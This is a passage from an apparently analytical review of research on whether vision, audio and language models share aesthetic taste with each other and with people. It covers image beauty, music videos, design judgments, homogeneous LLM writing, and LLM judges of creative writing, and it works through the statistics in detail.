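In brain scans of four people looking at the same pictures, activity in several visual areas was also lower for pictures that the raters had enjoyed more, but the significant correlations were only between −0.03 and −0.10. Tang and colleagues note that energy use may be correlated with other properties, such as complexity, and that people do not enjoy looking at a blank wall, even though it takes little effort. Low activity can't count as a network's own preference, because a network does nothing to seek it and the researchers could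 treat it as a sign of liking only by comparing it with people's ratings.

### An argument for objective beauty

*Representing Beauty*, by the digital humanities researcher Alexander Rusnak, draws a much bolder conclusion from networks that nobody had fitted to ratings. Rusnak took photographs from Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a large collection with scores for aesthetic quality, and measured neighbour overlap between DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and networks of the CLIP type. The overlap was higher for photographs with high scores than for those with low or middling ones. The argument from this finding to an objective basis for beauty has roughly four steps:

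1. Different networks represent beautiful photographs more alike than ugly ones.
2. The networks learned from different data, and some had no access to language, so they did not simply copy what people say about beauty.
3. Networks that learn separately become alike where they pick up real structure in the world.
4. Beautiful photographs therefore share some real structure, and beauty is not just a social convention.

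Rusnak argues that beauty has a basis in the physical world. People perceive that basis and put it into the things they make, including the photographs that networks learn from. Rusnak does not claim that beauty is independent of people, but the argument still challenges constructivism, the view that standards of beauty are products of culture and have no deeper basis.

Even the first step may not hold, because photographs with high and low scores may differ in more than beauty. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated many networks' representations into a common space and measured how similar they were for each picture. They were most similar for clear, typical examples of a category and least similar for cluttered, ambiguous or unusual pictures. If the contest voters gave cluttered photographs lower scores, the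 networks' representations would be more similar for the winners even if beauty had no effect.

Other results support this explanation. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) reports that three networks all led to the correct label for 68% of pictures with high neighbour overlap, but for only 24% of those with low overlap. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) selected pictures that vision networks represented alike, without considering beauty. On those pictures, the similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high as on a random selection. So a difference between two groups of photographs can easily arise by accident. A finding by Saha and colleagues fits this explanation less well, because they saw no significant link between agreement and how easily people could recognise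 or name what a picture showed.

Subject matter could have a similar effect. In a set of 1,000 photographs with ten neighbours each, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. If the photographs fell into 20 subjects of 50 each, and each network picked a photograph's neighbours at random from its own subject, the expected overlap would rise to 10/49, or about 0.20. If the liked photographs divided neatly into sunsets, portraits and birds and the disliked ones did not, the liked photographs would have a higher overlap even if the networks agreed only on subject.

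Rusnak also found that liked photographs were more similar to each other within a single network, and more so in larger networks. The effect on the overlap depends on whether the search for neighbours covers all the photographs or only the liked ones, which the paper does not specify. If it covers all of them, tightly clustered liked photographs will mostly have each other as neighbours in both networks, which raises the overlap. If it covers only the liked ones, tight clustering could lower the overlap, because it would then depend on finer distinctions between photographs.

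The paper reports no correction for chance. With only 250 pictures, the chance level of neighbour overlap would be 0.04 instead of 0.01, so groups of unequal size are not directly comparable. A better test would compare equal numbers of liked and disliked photographs of the same subject. AVA's subject and style labels, described in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (2014), make this possible.

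One study, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025), did hold the subject roughly constant. It used pairs of images generated from the same written prompt, where a person had chosen the better image in each pair. Vision models' representations of the chosen images matched language models' representations of the prompts more closely than those of the rejected images did. This supports the realist, since a difference in subject can't easily explain it. But He and colleagues interpret the result as a better fit between image and prompt, which people also look for when choosing.

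They also found that turning photographs grey hardly affected the match between vision and language models, whereas removing the objects or the background reduced it. Colour matters to beauty, at least in the paintings that Mikuni and colleagues studied, so if the match doesn't depend on colour, it is at most a partial guide to beauty.

### The constructivist reading

A constructivist can use human habits to explain why different networks represent photographs more similarly when people like them. People photograph what they admire, delete the failures, and post and share the best of the rest. Networks therefore train on more of the kinds of picture that people like, and they may agree more about whatever is common in their training data, as language models do about common words. On this account, if people mostly posted other kinds of picture, networks would come to agree more about those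 instead.

This undermines the second step of the argument, even for networks that learned only from images. Rusnak stresses that people filter the data by aesthetic quality, and considers this part of how networks come to represent beauty. If so, the networks don't provide independent evidence about beauty. Their agreement could reflect something in the world that draws people to certain pictures, or only people's preference for those pictures.

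The scores also come from a narrow source. *A Survey on Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2021) describes AVA as about 255,000 photographs from 963 contests on the website dpchallenge.com. Each contest had a title and description, so voters may have rewarded photographs for suiting the theme. According to *NIMA* (2017), about 200 amateur photographers scored each picture, and most average scores were close to 5.5 out of 10. People who enter photography contests learn many of the same rules about focus, lighting and composition, so their agreement may reflect those rules more than what people in general find beautiful.

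Some photographers break such rules on purpose. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) tests HPSv3, a reward model that learned to score images from people's choices between them. The researchers picked 2,928 AVA photographs with deliberately "anti-aesthetic" qualities and generated a clean, polished image of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt specified the anti-aesthetic qualities. A constructivist would say that the model had learned one standard of taste and applied it even where the photographer and the prompt called for another.

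The realist can reply that habits need explaining too, and that people from different cultures often like the same things. *Universal Beauty of Abstract Artwork Predicted by Artificial Neural Network Models*, a conference abstract, reports that 617 people largely agreed about the beauty of abstract ink paintings. Western participants, who knew the style less well, were about as consistent as Eastern ones, so familiarity with a style can't be the only reason people agree about it. But both groups probably had access to much of the same film, advertising and design, and two groups can be equally consistent while preferring different paintings.

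A preference for the typical might explain part of both views. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that people find faces more attractive the closer they are to the average face, and Saha and colleagues found that networks agree most about typical pictures. Networks could then represent liked pictures more alike because those pictures are typical. Being typical is a fact about a picture, but only relative to what a person or network has learned from, since a face that is average in Vienna may be unusual in Tokyo.

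To separate the two readings, researchers could take pictures that one culture likes and another dislikes, match them for subject and clarity, and measure which ones networks represent most alike. If the networks agreed most about the pictures preferred by the culture that supplied most of their training pictures, that would support the constructivist explanation. A second experiment could train networks on footage that nobody had selected for its looks, such as recordings from fixed street cameras. If those networks still agreed more about the photographs that people find beautiful, human selection could not be the reason.

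## Models ranking songs, music videos and designs

To get a beauty score from an object-recognition network, researchers had to fit a function that predicted human ratings from the network's internal features. Newer models that accept pictures or sound as well as text can answer a question directly, such as which of two music videos is better. These models convert their own features into an answer, so when two of them agree, their agreement covers the judgment as well as the information behind it.

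### Songs and music videos

In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge songs and music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups, including BLACKPINK and TWICE. Six audio models judged 373 songs by sound alone, and 28 vision-language models, which take in images and text, judged 278 official music videos without the sound. The researchers withheld titles and popularity figures, and compared each group's songs or videos only with others by the same group.

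In each question, the model had to pick one of two items. Models often favour an item because of its position, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, five times each. An item earned a point each time the model picked it, and the totals gave the model's ranking. A model that always picked the first item would give every item the same total, and so would have no ranking.

To measure how well all the models agreed about one group's work, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. One adds up the ranks that each item gets from the m models. If the models agree, these totals are far apart, and if they don't, the totals are close to their average. With n items and no ties, and with S as the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average,

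W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Suppose two models rank three songs in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. The songs' ranks add up to 4, 5 and 9, which differ from their average of 6 by 2, 1 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so S is 14 and W is 168/216, or 0.78.

W ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for the groups' songs and from 0.470 to 0.769 for their videos. These figures are not directly comparable, because even unrelated rankings produce totals that differ by luck. Their average W is 1/m, which is 0.17 for six models but only 0.04 for 28. Converting W to the average Spearman correlation between two models removes this problem:

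average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

In the example, the three pairs of models have correlations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and both methods give an average of 0.67. For Red Velvet's songs, a W of 0.334 with six models converts to an average correlation of 0.20. For BLACKPINK's videos, a W of 0.769 with 28 models converts to 0.76.

| | Songs (6 models) | Videos (28 models) |
|---|---|---|
| W, lowest and highest group | 0.137 and 0.427 | 0.470 and 0.769 |
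| Average W for unrelated rankings | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average correlation, lowest and highest group | −0.04 and 0.31 | 0.45 and 0.76 |
| Average correlation, all groups | 0.16 | 0.57 |

In the raw figures, models appeared to agree about twice as much on videos as on songs (an average W of 0.59 against 0.30). After the conversion, the ratio is more than three to one.

The 28 video models came from five families, so they are not independent. Many differed only in size or in whether they reasoned at length before answering, and twelve were versions of one model, InternVL3.5. But similarity within families can't explain all of the agreement. Of the 378 pairs of models, 102 were within a family. Even if all of those had agreed perfectly, the other pairs would still have to average a correlation of 0.41 for the overall average to be 0.57.

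The low agreement on songs is harder to interpret. The reasoning version of the audio model Qwen3-Omni produced rankings almost unrelated to any other model's, including its own non-reasoning version's (correlation −0.09). Leaving it out raises the average correlation from 0.16 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues repeated every question but don't report how consistent each model's rankings were across repetitions, so it is unclear whether the audio models had different tastes or were just poor at telling songs apart.

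The instructions may also have created some of the agreement. Wang and colleagues told each model to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan, and gave it a checklist. For videos, the checklist included choreography, camera work, styling, editing and production value. Models that apply the same checklist can agree without having the same taste. Videos may also differ more visibly in quality than songs by one professional group, which would raise agreement, as it did for smells.

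No panel of people ranked the same songs or videos. The earlier study of dance videos implies a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2 between two people's judgments. The video models agreed with each other far more than that, but the viewers in that study reported how much they enjoyed the videos, while the models judged craft against a list.

The models' rankings of songs had little to do with their rankings of the matching videos. The average correlation between an audio model and a video model was 0.06. "More & More" by TWICE came first among the group's videos and tenth among the songs, while "YES or YES" came first among the songs and twentieth among the videos. The correlation was low partly because the audio models agreed so little with each other. Even if the song and video rankings reflected exactly the same underlying quality, the average correlation would be only about √(0.16 × 0.57),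 or 0.30. The actual figure is a fifth of that, so the audio and video models probably judged mostly different things.

For three groups, Wang and colleagues compared the models' combined video ranking with YouTube views about a week after release. The correlation was 0.66 for AESPA, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, and only AESPA's was significant after correction for multiple tests. Views also depend on promotion and the size of a group's fan base at the time. The models may also have learned from the web which videos were hits, although the researchers instructed them not to identify the songs.

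### From perception to preference

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents data that can show whether models differ in how they perceive pictures or only in which ones they prefer. The study used ten scenes, each processed in seven ways to fit a wide range of brightness onto an ordinary screen. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which of two versions had more contrast, was more colourful and had better overall quality. Twenty people had already compared the same versions.

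If models perceive pictures alike but have different preferences, they should disagree more about overall quality than about contrast or colour. The difference was small. Averaged over the 15 pairs of models, two models chose different pictures in 36% of comparisons for contrast, 33% for colourfulness and 38% for overall quality. Two models answering at random would differ in 50%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit the prediction, disagreeing in 10% of comparisons on contrast and 20% on overall quality, but five of the 15 pairs agreed more on overall quality than on contrast. Most of the disagreement was therefore already present in judgments that didn't require the models to say which picture was better.

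The models also seemed to differ in how they weighted visual qualities when judging a picture overall. Mehmood and colleagues expressed each model's overall scores as a weighted sum of its contrast and colourfulness scores. People and most of the models, including InternVL3.5, gave more weight to colourfulness, while Grok 4.1 relied heavily on contrast and gave colourfulness little weight. Grok and InternVL3.5 chose different pictures in 65% of the comparisons of overall quality, more than if both had guessed. But they also differed in 52% of the comparisons of contrast, so they weren't just giving different weights to the same judgements.

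Two features of the procedure could hide a larger gap between perception and preference. Each model answered all three questions in one reply, so its answer to one may have influenced its answers to the others. The researchers also don't report showing the pictures in both orders. If two models both tended to pick the first picture, they would seem to agree on every question.

Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, also found only a small drop in agreement from perception to impression. They used six models that represent words and pictures in the same space to rank nearly 5,000 plain grey shapes, such as chairs and jars, on many pairs of adjectives. For example, subtracting the representation of "messy" from that of "elegant" gives a direction, and an object's elegance score is how far it lies along that direction. The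 score comes from how the model represents words and is not fitted to human ratings.

The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.44 for geometric pairs such as tall and short, 0.36 for pairs that describe an impression, such as modern and traditional, and 0.14 for pairs with no connection to a grey shape, such as loud and quiet. The last figure shows that the models share some associations that have no basis in the object.

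Many of the impression words describe a style without praising it, so the ratings are only a weak test of whether models agree about quality. The correlation was 0.53 for minimalist and ornate but only 0.30 for luxurious and cheap, a pair closer to a judgment of worth. It was lower still, at 0.24, for masculine and feminine, which praises neither side, so evaluation can't be the only thing that lowers agreement. Bux and colleagues collected no human ratings, and they warn that models can agree on which jar is elegant without agreeing with people.

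### Designers' choices and position bias

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with those of professional designers. Four image generators each produced a design, such as a poster or logo, for the same brief. Ten designers, in two panels of five, compared the results on nine criteria, including colour harmony, typography and overall preference. Six openly available vision-language models then made the same comparisons.

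The models agreed with the majority of the designers in 51% to 54% of comparisons, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared this with a human ceiling of 74%, the average share of the five designers who sided with the majority. That ceiling is too high, because each designer's own vote helps form the majority. Five people choosing at random would score about 69% on the same measure.

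A fairer test compares each designer with the majority of the other four and counts a tie as half. All five designers agreed in 17.3% of comparisons, and every designer scores 1 in these. In another 36.1% they split four to one, for an average score of 0.8. In the remaining 46.6% they split three to two. Here the three designers in the majority face a tie among the others and the two in the minority lose, for an average of 0.3. The overall score is

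0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

Raters who choose at random score 0.5 on this measure. The models were still worse than a designer, but the designers agreed with each other only modestly. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on the designers' choices, and it reached 61%. They describe this as well below the human ceiling, but it is about as good as another designer.

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the models' poor performance to position bias, the tendency to choose an image because of where it appears. They showed the models every pair in both orders. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of pairs received the same letter both times, meaning the model chose a different image when the order changed. The researchers counted these pairs as half right. Qwen3-VL-4B repeated its letter in 77.5% of pairs and agreed with the designers in 63% of the rest, so its score was about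 0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63, or 0.53.

But removing the position bias would probably not fix the problem. The largest version of Qwen3-VL gave the same letter in only 46% of pairs, but it agreed with the designers on just 57% of the remaining pairs, and its overall score barely changed, at 0.54. The smaller version may have looked more accurate only because it stuck to its choice when the answer was obvious. A model guessing at random would repeat its letter half the time, so a rate of 46% isn't clear evidence of bias. HPSv2.1, a reward model that scores each image separately and so can't have a position bias, also reached only 54%.

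Similar models match people's ratings much more closely on photographs. In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) had six small open models rate 3,000 photographs. One of the six was also among Zhu and colleagues' judges. The models' average scores correlated at 0.835 with the average ratings of about 25 people per photograph. Some of the models may have been trained on these photographs, but probably not enough to explain the result. The task was also easier than judging the designs, because an ordinary collection includes plainly bad photographs, while the designers were choosing between four competent answers to the same brief.

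The models' scores also predicted individual people's ratings less well than average ratings. Their correlation with individual ratings was 0.600 for photographs and 0.281 for artworks. Much of this drop comes from differences in personal taste. Two people's ratings of the same artworks correlate at only 0.188, so even a perfect predictor of the average rating would correlate with one person's ratings at only about √0.188, or 0.43.

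More capable models may also do better on design. *AUV-Bench* (2026) found that leading models agreed moderately with professional designers about the look of app and website interfaces. They were much worse at explaining faults, and the best model identified which principle a spoiled design broke, and where, in only 24.7% of cases.

### Agreement with each other and with people

Models can agree with each other for reasons that have nothing to do with human taste. If two models each match people's choices in 53% of comparisons, they could match each other in anything from 6%, if they never make the same mistake, to 100%, if they make all the same mistakes. The range is narrow when both models are close to people's choices. Two models that each match people in 95% of comparisons must match each other in at least 90%.

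*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) reports that three vision-language models agreed with each other more than with people when judging which of two generated images showed stronger evidence of a particular value. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average kappa was 0.55 between pairs of models and 0.30 between pairs of people. The best model's agreement with the majority of people was only 0.30, and the other two models scored 0.12 to 0.14.

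The models rarely called a pair equal, even when people did. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, while most models did so for only 5. In the 30 pairs where most people chose an image, most models chose the same one 22 times. Wang and colleagues' models had to pick a winner every time, so their rankings can't show whether people would have rated the options about the same.

Models can also rank things much as people do but score them differently. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), a study run by a company that sells beauty advice, four commercial models rated the attractiveness of faces that 2,513 people had also rated. The models' rankings correlated strongly with people's, and all but Grok agreed strongly with each other, but the models consistently gave higher scores than people did. The close match in ranking fits the high agreement among people about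 faces.

A model can give consistent answers without closely matching people's rankings. In Mehmood and colleagues' study, Claude changed its answer between repetitions in fewer than 2% of cases for both contrast and colourfulness. Its ranking of the seven processing methods correlated with people's at 0.93 for colourfulness but only 0.54 for contrast.

### Models that play human viewers

One possible remedy for a model whose taste differs from people's is to tell it whose taste to imitate. Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in *AesBiasBench* and found that telling a model the viewer's age, gender or education shifted its judgments of pictures, especially in smaller models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, predicted that women and younger people would feel fear more often.

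*Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad, 2026) checked whether such shifts match real differences between people. The researchers wrote a short profile of each person who had rated two sets of photographs and one of paintings, then had a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, rate the same pictures in that person's role. For comparison, the model also rated them without a profile. The researchers used human ratings to adjust both sets of answers to how people use the scale.

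The model predicted the average ratings of photographs slightly better without the profiles. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.056 without them and 0.062 with them in one collection, and 0.061 and 0.063 in the other. The profiles seemed to help for paintings, where the error was 0.073 with them and 0.079 without them, but the instructions were also worded differently. On about half of the photographs, every simulated viewer gave the same score.

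The researchers also tested whether the simulated viewers reproduced differences in how people with more and less interest in art rated paintings. The match between the predicted and real gaps was 0.229, where 1 would be perfect. Most of this match came from predicting that people interested in art give higher ratings overall. Once the researchers removed the average gap, leaving only how the gap varied from painting to painting, the match fell to 0.032. There may have been no reliable variation to reproduce, because when the researchers split the real raters into two halves, the remaining gaps in one half didn't predict those in the other.

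In one collection of photographs, the model's ratings rose with the simulated viewer's photographic experience, whereas the harshest real raters were amateur photographers, who were in the middle of the experience range. The comments the model wrote in each role still differed enough for a simple classifier to predict the simulated viewer's experience better than chance.

These results come from one small model that always gave its most likely rating. A profile that made another rating more likely, but not the most likely, had no visible effect. A method that used the probabilities of all the ratings might find more variety among the simulated viewers.

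## Language models as writers and judges of prose

Researchers can look for shared taste in what language models write as well as in how they judge writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to requests with no single right answer, such as those for a slogan or a metaphor. They took about 26,000 of these requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 31,250 human judgments of models' answers to 50 of the requests. According to the University of Washington (2026), the paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

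### How alike models' answers are

In the main experiment, 25 models each answered 100 requests 50 times. To compare two answers, the researchers turned each into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the inner product, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers in each list. For example, the lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) have an inner product of 6, and each has a length of √10, so their similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. Lists that point in the same direction score 1.

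In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers from different models shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

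Any two descriptions of the same phone case will have a lot in common, so it isn't fair to compare 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 that answers to unrelated requests scored. For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took answers from 43 of the models and measured the similarity between those that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they sorted the answers into ideas. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what one would expect if they never had the same idea, though 0.82 is clearly higher.

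Some repetition remains after this correction. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas. But both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the gap is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other.

Jiang and colleagues also compared models directly by counting how many models produced the 50 most similar answers to a request. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore overlap, but they are far from identical.

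The clearest agreement was on metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model identify what each answer compared time to. Of the 43 models' 2,150 answers, 90% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving, with some answers making more than one comparison. Newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tested, so it is an unusually favourable example of agreement.

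People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so it is also unclear whether their metaphors would be more varied than the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting metaphors from people online, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the metaphors.

### Why models might write alike

Similar writing is only indirect evidence of similar taste. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so its most frequent answer is the most probable one, which may not be the one it would rate highest. Similarly, people open letters with "I hope you are well" without thinking it is an especially good sentence.

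One possible cause of this agreement is shared training text. Models that learned from the same web pages have all seen time compared to a river many times. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that training matters. The study asked 35 models to come up with inventions by connecting two unrelated things. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 compared the barnacles on a whale to the dust mites on a mattress, and proposed a whale-grooming drone as the counterpart of a vacuum cleaner. About one in five inventions shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same item. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to share properties as models from different companies.

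This fits an explanation based on training, but it doesn't show whether data or tuning methods are responsible, because a company's models usually share both. Schapiro and colleagues also gave the tasks to 75 people, whose answers drew on different areas of meaning from the models' answers. This suggests the models' shared ideas were not just the ones that would occur to anybody. But the people also scored lower than nearly every model, so part of the difference may come from how well each group did the tasks.

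Tuning could narrow a model's writing further. If the people who compare answers slightly prefer familiar ones, rewarding the model for the answers they choose could make a common answer nearly universal. Kirk and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that tuning with human feedback makes a model's output less varied than training it on example answers does. Jiang and colleagues say they have not established the cause of the similarity. They plan to test base models too, which could show whether tuning also makes different companies' models more alike.

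Sampling settings can exaggerate the similarity. Jiang and colleagues mostly used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely words, up to a total probability of 90%. If one word has a probability of 92%, the model always produces it. This can make a model's most likely answer even more common, but it doesn't explain why different models have the same most likely answer.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, a method designed to increase variety. It reduced the most extreme repetition but left most answers similar, which suggests that sampling may not be the main cause. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p may not increase variety at all. They reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected and found no improvement.

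Changing the request had a clearer effect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled.

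Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, got more varied answers from a model by drawing at random from ten standing instructions they had chosen to make it behave in different ways. Another language model scored the answers. Across three small models, diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

These experiments changed the instructions but not the weights. The river metaphor may therefore reflect what models treat as a normal answer to a plain request, rather than what they consider good writing. A more direct test of taste would be to have models rank each other's metaphors without knowing which model wrote them, then check whether each model preferred the ones it writes most often.

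### Ratings where people disagree

Jiang and colleagues also compared models' ratings with people's. For each of 750 answers, 25 people gave a rating from 1 to 5, and for each of 500 pairs, 25 people said which answer was better. The researchers then used models to rate the answers in three ways. They measured how predictable each answer was to 56 language models, scored it with six reward models, and asked two language models to judge it under two sets of criteria.

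The table shows the average Spearman correlation between these scores and people's average ratings. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly across the scale.

| Source of the score | All 750 answers | 120 most disputed | 90 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability to language models | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
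| Model judges | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

For the 30 most disputed answers, all three correlations were close to zero, although 30 answers are too few for a precise estimate.

Part of the decline would occur even if the models judged disputed answers as well as any others. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, so the most disputed answers all have averages near 3 and are hard to rank. Their averages are also noisier. Suppose that in the full set the true averages have a variance of 0.25 and individual ratings of the same answer have a variance of 1. With 25 raters, the noise variance of an average is 1/25, or 0.04, and the noise ceiling is √(0.25/0.29), or 0.93. Evenly spread ratings have a variance of 2, so the noise variance doubles to 0.08. If the true averages of the disputed answers have a variance of only 0.04, the ceiling drops to √(0.04/0.12), or 0.58.

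The result also depends on how one measures disagreement. Jiang and colleagues describe it as consistent across six measures. For reward models, however, three of the six show no drop among the 120 most disputed answers, though most show one among the 60 most disputed. The decline in the predictability scores is more consistent.

Models also tracked people's ratings less well when the researchers removed answers with unusually high or low ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation fell from 0.43 for all 750 answers to 0.28 for the 598 that remained. Some decline is again inevitable, because the removed answers were the easiest to tell apart.

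Even a reward model that predicted average ratings perfectly would give similar scores to a divisive answer and a mediocre one if their average ratings were similar, as those of the bull terrier and farm photographs were.

Learning an average could also make models write alike. Suppose 55% of readers prefer the river metaphor and 45% prefer the thief, so a reward model scores the river slightly higher. Every model trained only to maximise this score would choose the river every time, even though readers were almost evenly divided. Jiang and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people rate about equally, and training then favours one of them.

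### Models as judges of writing

Model judges can agree moderately well about the same writing. To check their scoring method, Chen and colleagues had five models score 950 answers that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, gave to 95 of Jiang and colleagues' requests. The judges were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four OpenAI models. They rated the quality and novelty of each answer from 1 to 5, and the diversity of each set of ten answers to the same request.

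Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed between judges, Dₒ, with the disagreement Dₑ expected if their scores were assigned at random:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column of the table shows the average Spearman correlation across the ten pairs of judges.

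| Judgment | Alpha | Average correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of an answer | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Novelty of an answer | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Diversity of ten answers | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Models from different companies also agreed on quality. Gemini's quality ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.75, almost as high as the 0.77 between GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini agreed much less with the others about diversity.

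Agreement on novelty is weaker evidence of shared taste, because novelty here meant differing from Qwen3-1.7B's usual answers, and judging that is closer to perceiving a difference than to judging worth. For quality, the judges all followed the same criteria, as did the models that ranked music videos. Some of their agreement may also have been about which requests Qwen3-1.7B handled badly, rather than which of its ten answers to a request was best. Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, and they caution that agreement shows only that the judges are consistent.

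In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared how human readers and one open-source model rated 200 short stories on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. People had posted 100 of the stories on Reddit, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the other 100.

For the human-written stories, the judge's ratings correlated weakly at best with the readers'. Kendall's tau was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11 correlations. The judge also seemed to apply a different standard for creativity. Readers' creativity ratings were closely related to their ratings of novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to its ratings of elaboration and unrelated to its ratings of surprise.

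The judge's high scores make these results harder to interpret. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so at least about 90% of them got full marks. Scores that vary so little can't closely match readers' rankings, whatever the judge's taste. Readers may also have disagreed about what was surprising, which would lower the noise ceiling.

The judge's preference for stories written by models is stronger evidence of a difference in taste. The judge rated these stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave each of them a 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities. Readers saw significant differences only in authenticity and elaboration, and they also rated the models' stories higher on both. Because the stories came from five companies' models, the judge was not just favouring its own writing. But the human and model stories responded to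 different prompts, which may have affected the comparison.

### Better agreement with people

Other judges have preferred human writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model score 150 narratives written by people and 150 written by language models. The human narratives averaged 2.69 and the model-written ones 2.02. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen human narrative would outscore a randomly chosen model-written one about 76% of the time. In a small check on this and two other kinds of material, people picked the example labelled more creative 73% of the time.

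Lu and colleagues labelled the human narratives creative and the models' narratives uncreative because earlier research had found the models' plots less varied and more poorly paced. A judge could therefore do well by recognising human authorship, without agreeing with readers about which human story was better. The models that wrote these narratives were also older than those in Tutone and colleagues' study. Lu and colleagues tried many scoring methods, used the most successful one, and found that a judge's verdicts on the same text were only 40% consistent over three runs.

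The same approach worked less well for practical problems, where unconventional solutions scored 3.02 and conventional ones 2.60. It failed for research papers, where accepted and rejected submissions scored almost the same (2.84 and 2.85).

### A taste that readers may not share

Models may share a literary taste that readers do not. In Jiang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with readers' average ratings at 0.43. If two models each correlated with readers at that level and their errors were unrelated, they should correlate with each other at 0.43², or 0.18. In Chen and colleagues' study, which used requests from the same collection, the correlation between model judges on quality averaged 0.65. Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if noise limited a perfect predictor to 0.8, correcting for it would raise 0.43 to only 0.54, and the expected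 correlation between models to 0.29.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different answers and different judges. Newer judges may agree with readers more closely than GPT-4o did, and a small model's obvious failures may have made it easy for judges to agree. Tutone and colleagues' results fit the pattern, but they come from a single judge, and Lu and colleagues found the opposite preference. The pattern is worth testing, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

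Researchers could first use Jiang and colleagues' data to test whether models agree with each other more than their agreement with readers predicts, since several reward models and judges scored the same 750 answers that people rated. A stronger test would use competent stories written by people and models from the same prompts, with judges from several companies and enough readers to estimate the noise. The judges' shared taste could still be a preference for something simple, such as length or polish, so researchers would need to compare stories alike in those respects.

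## Moral dilemmas put to people in many countries and to many models

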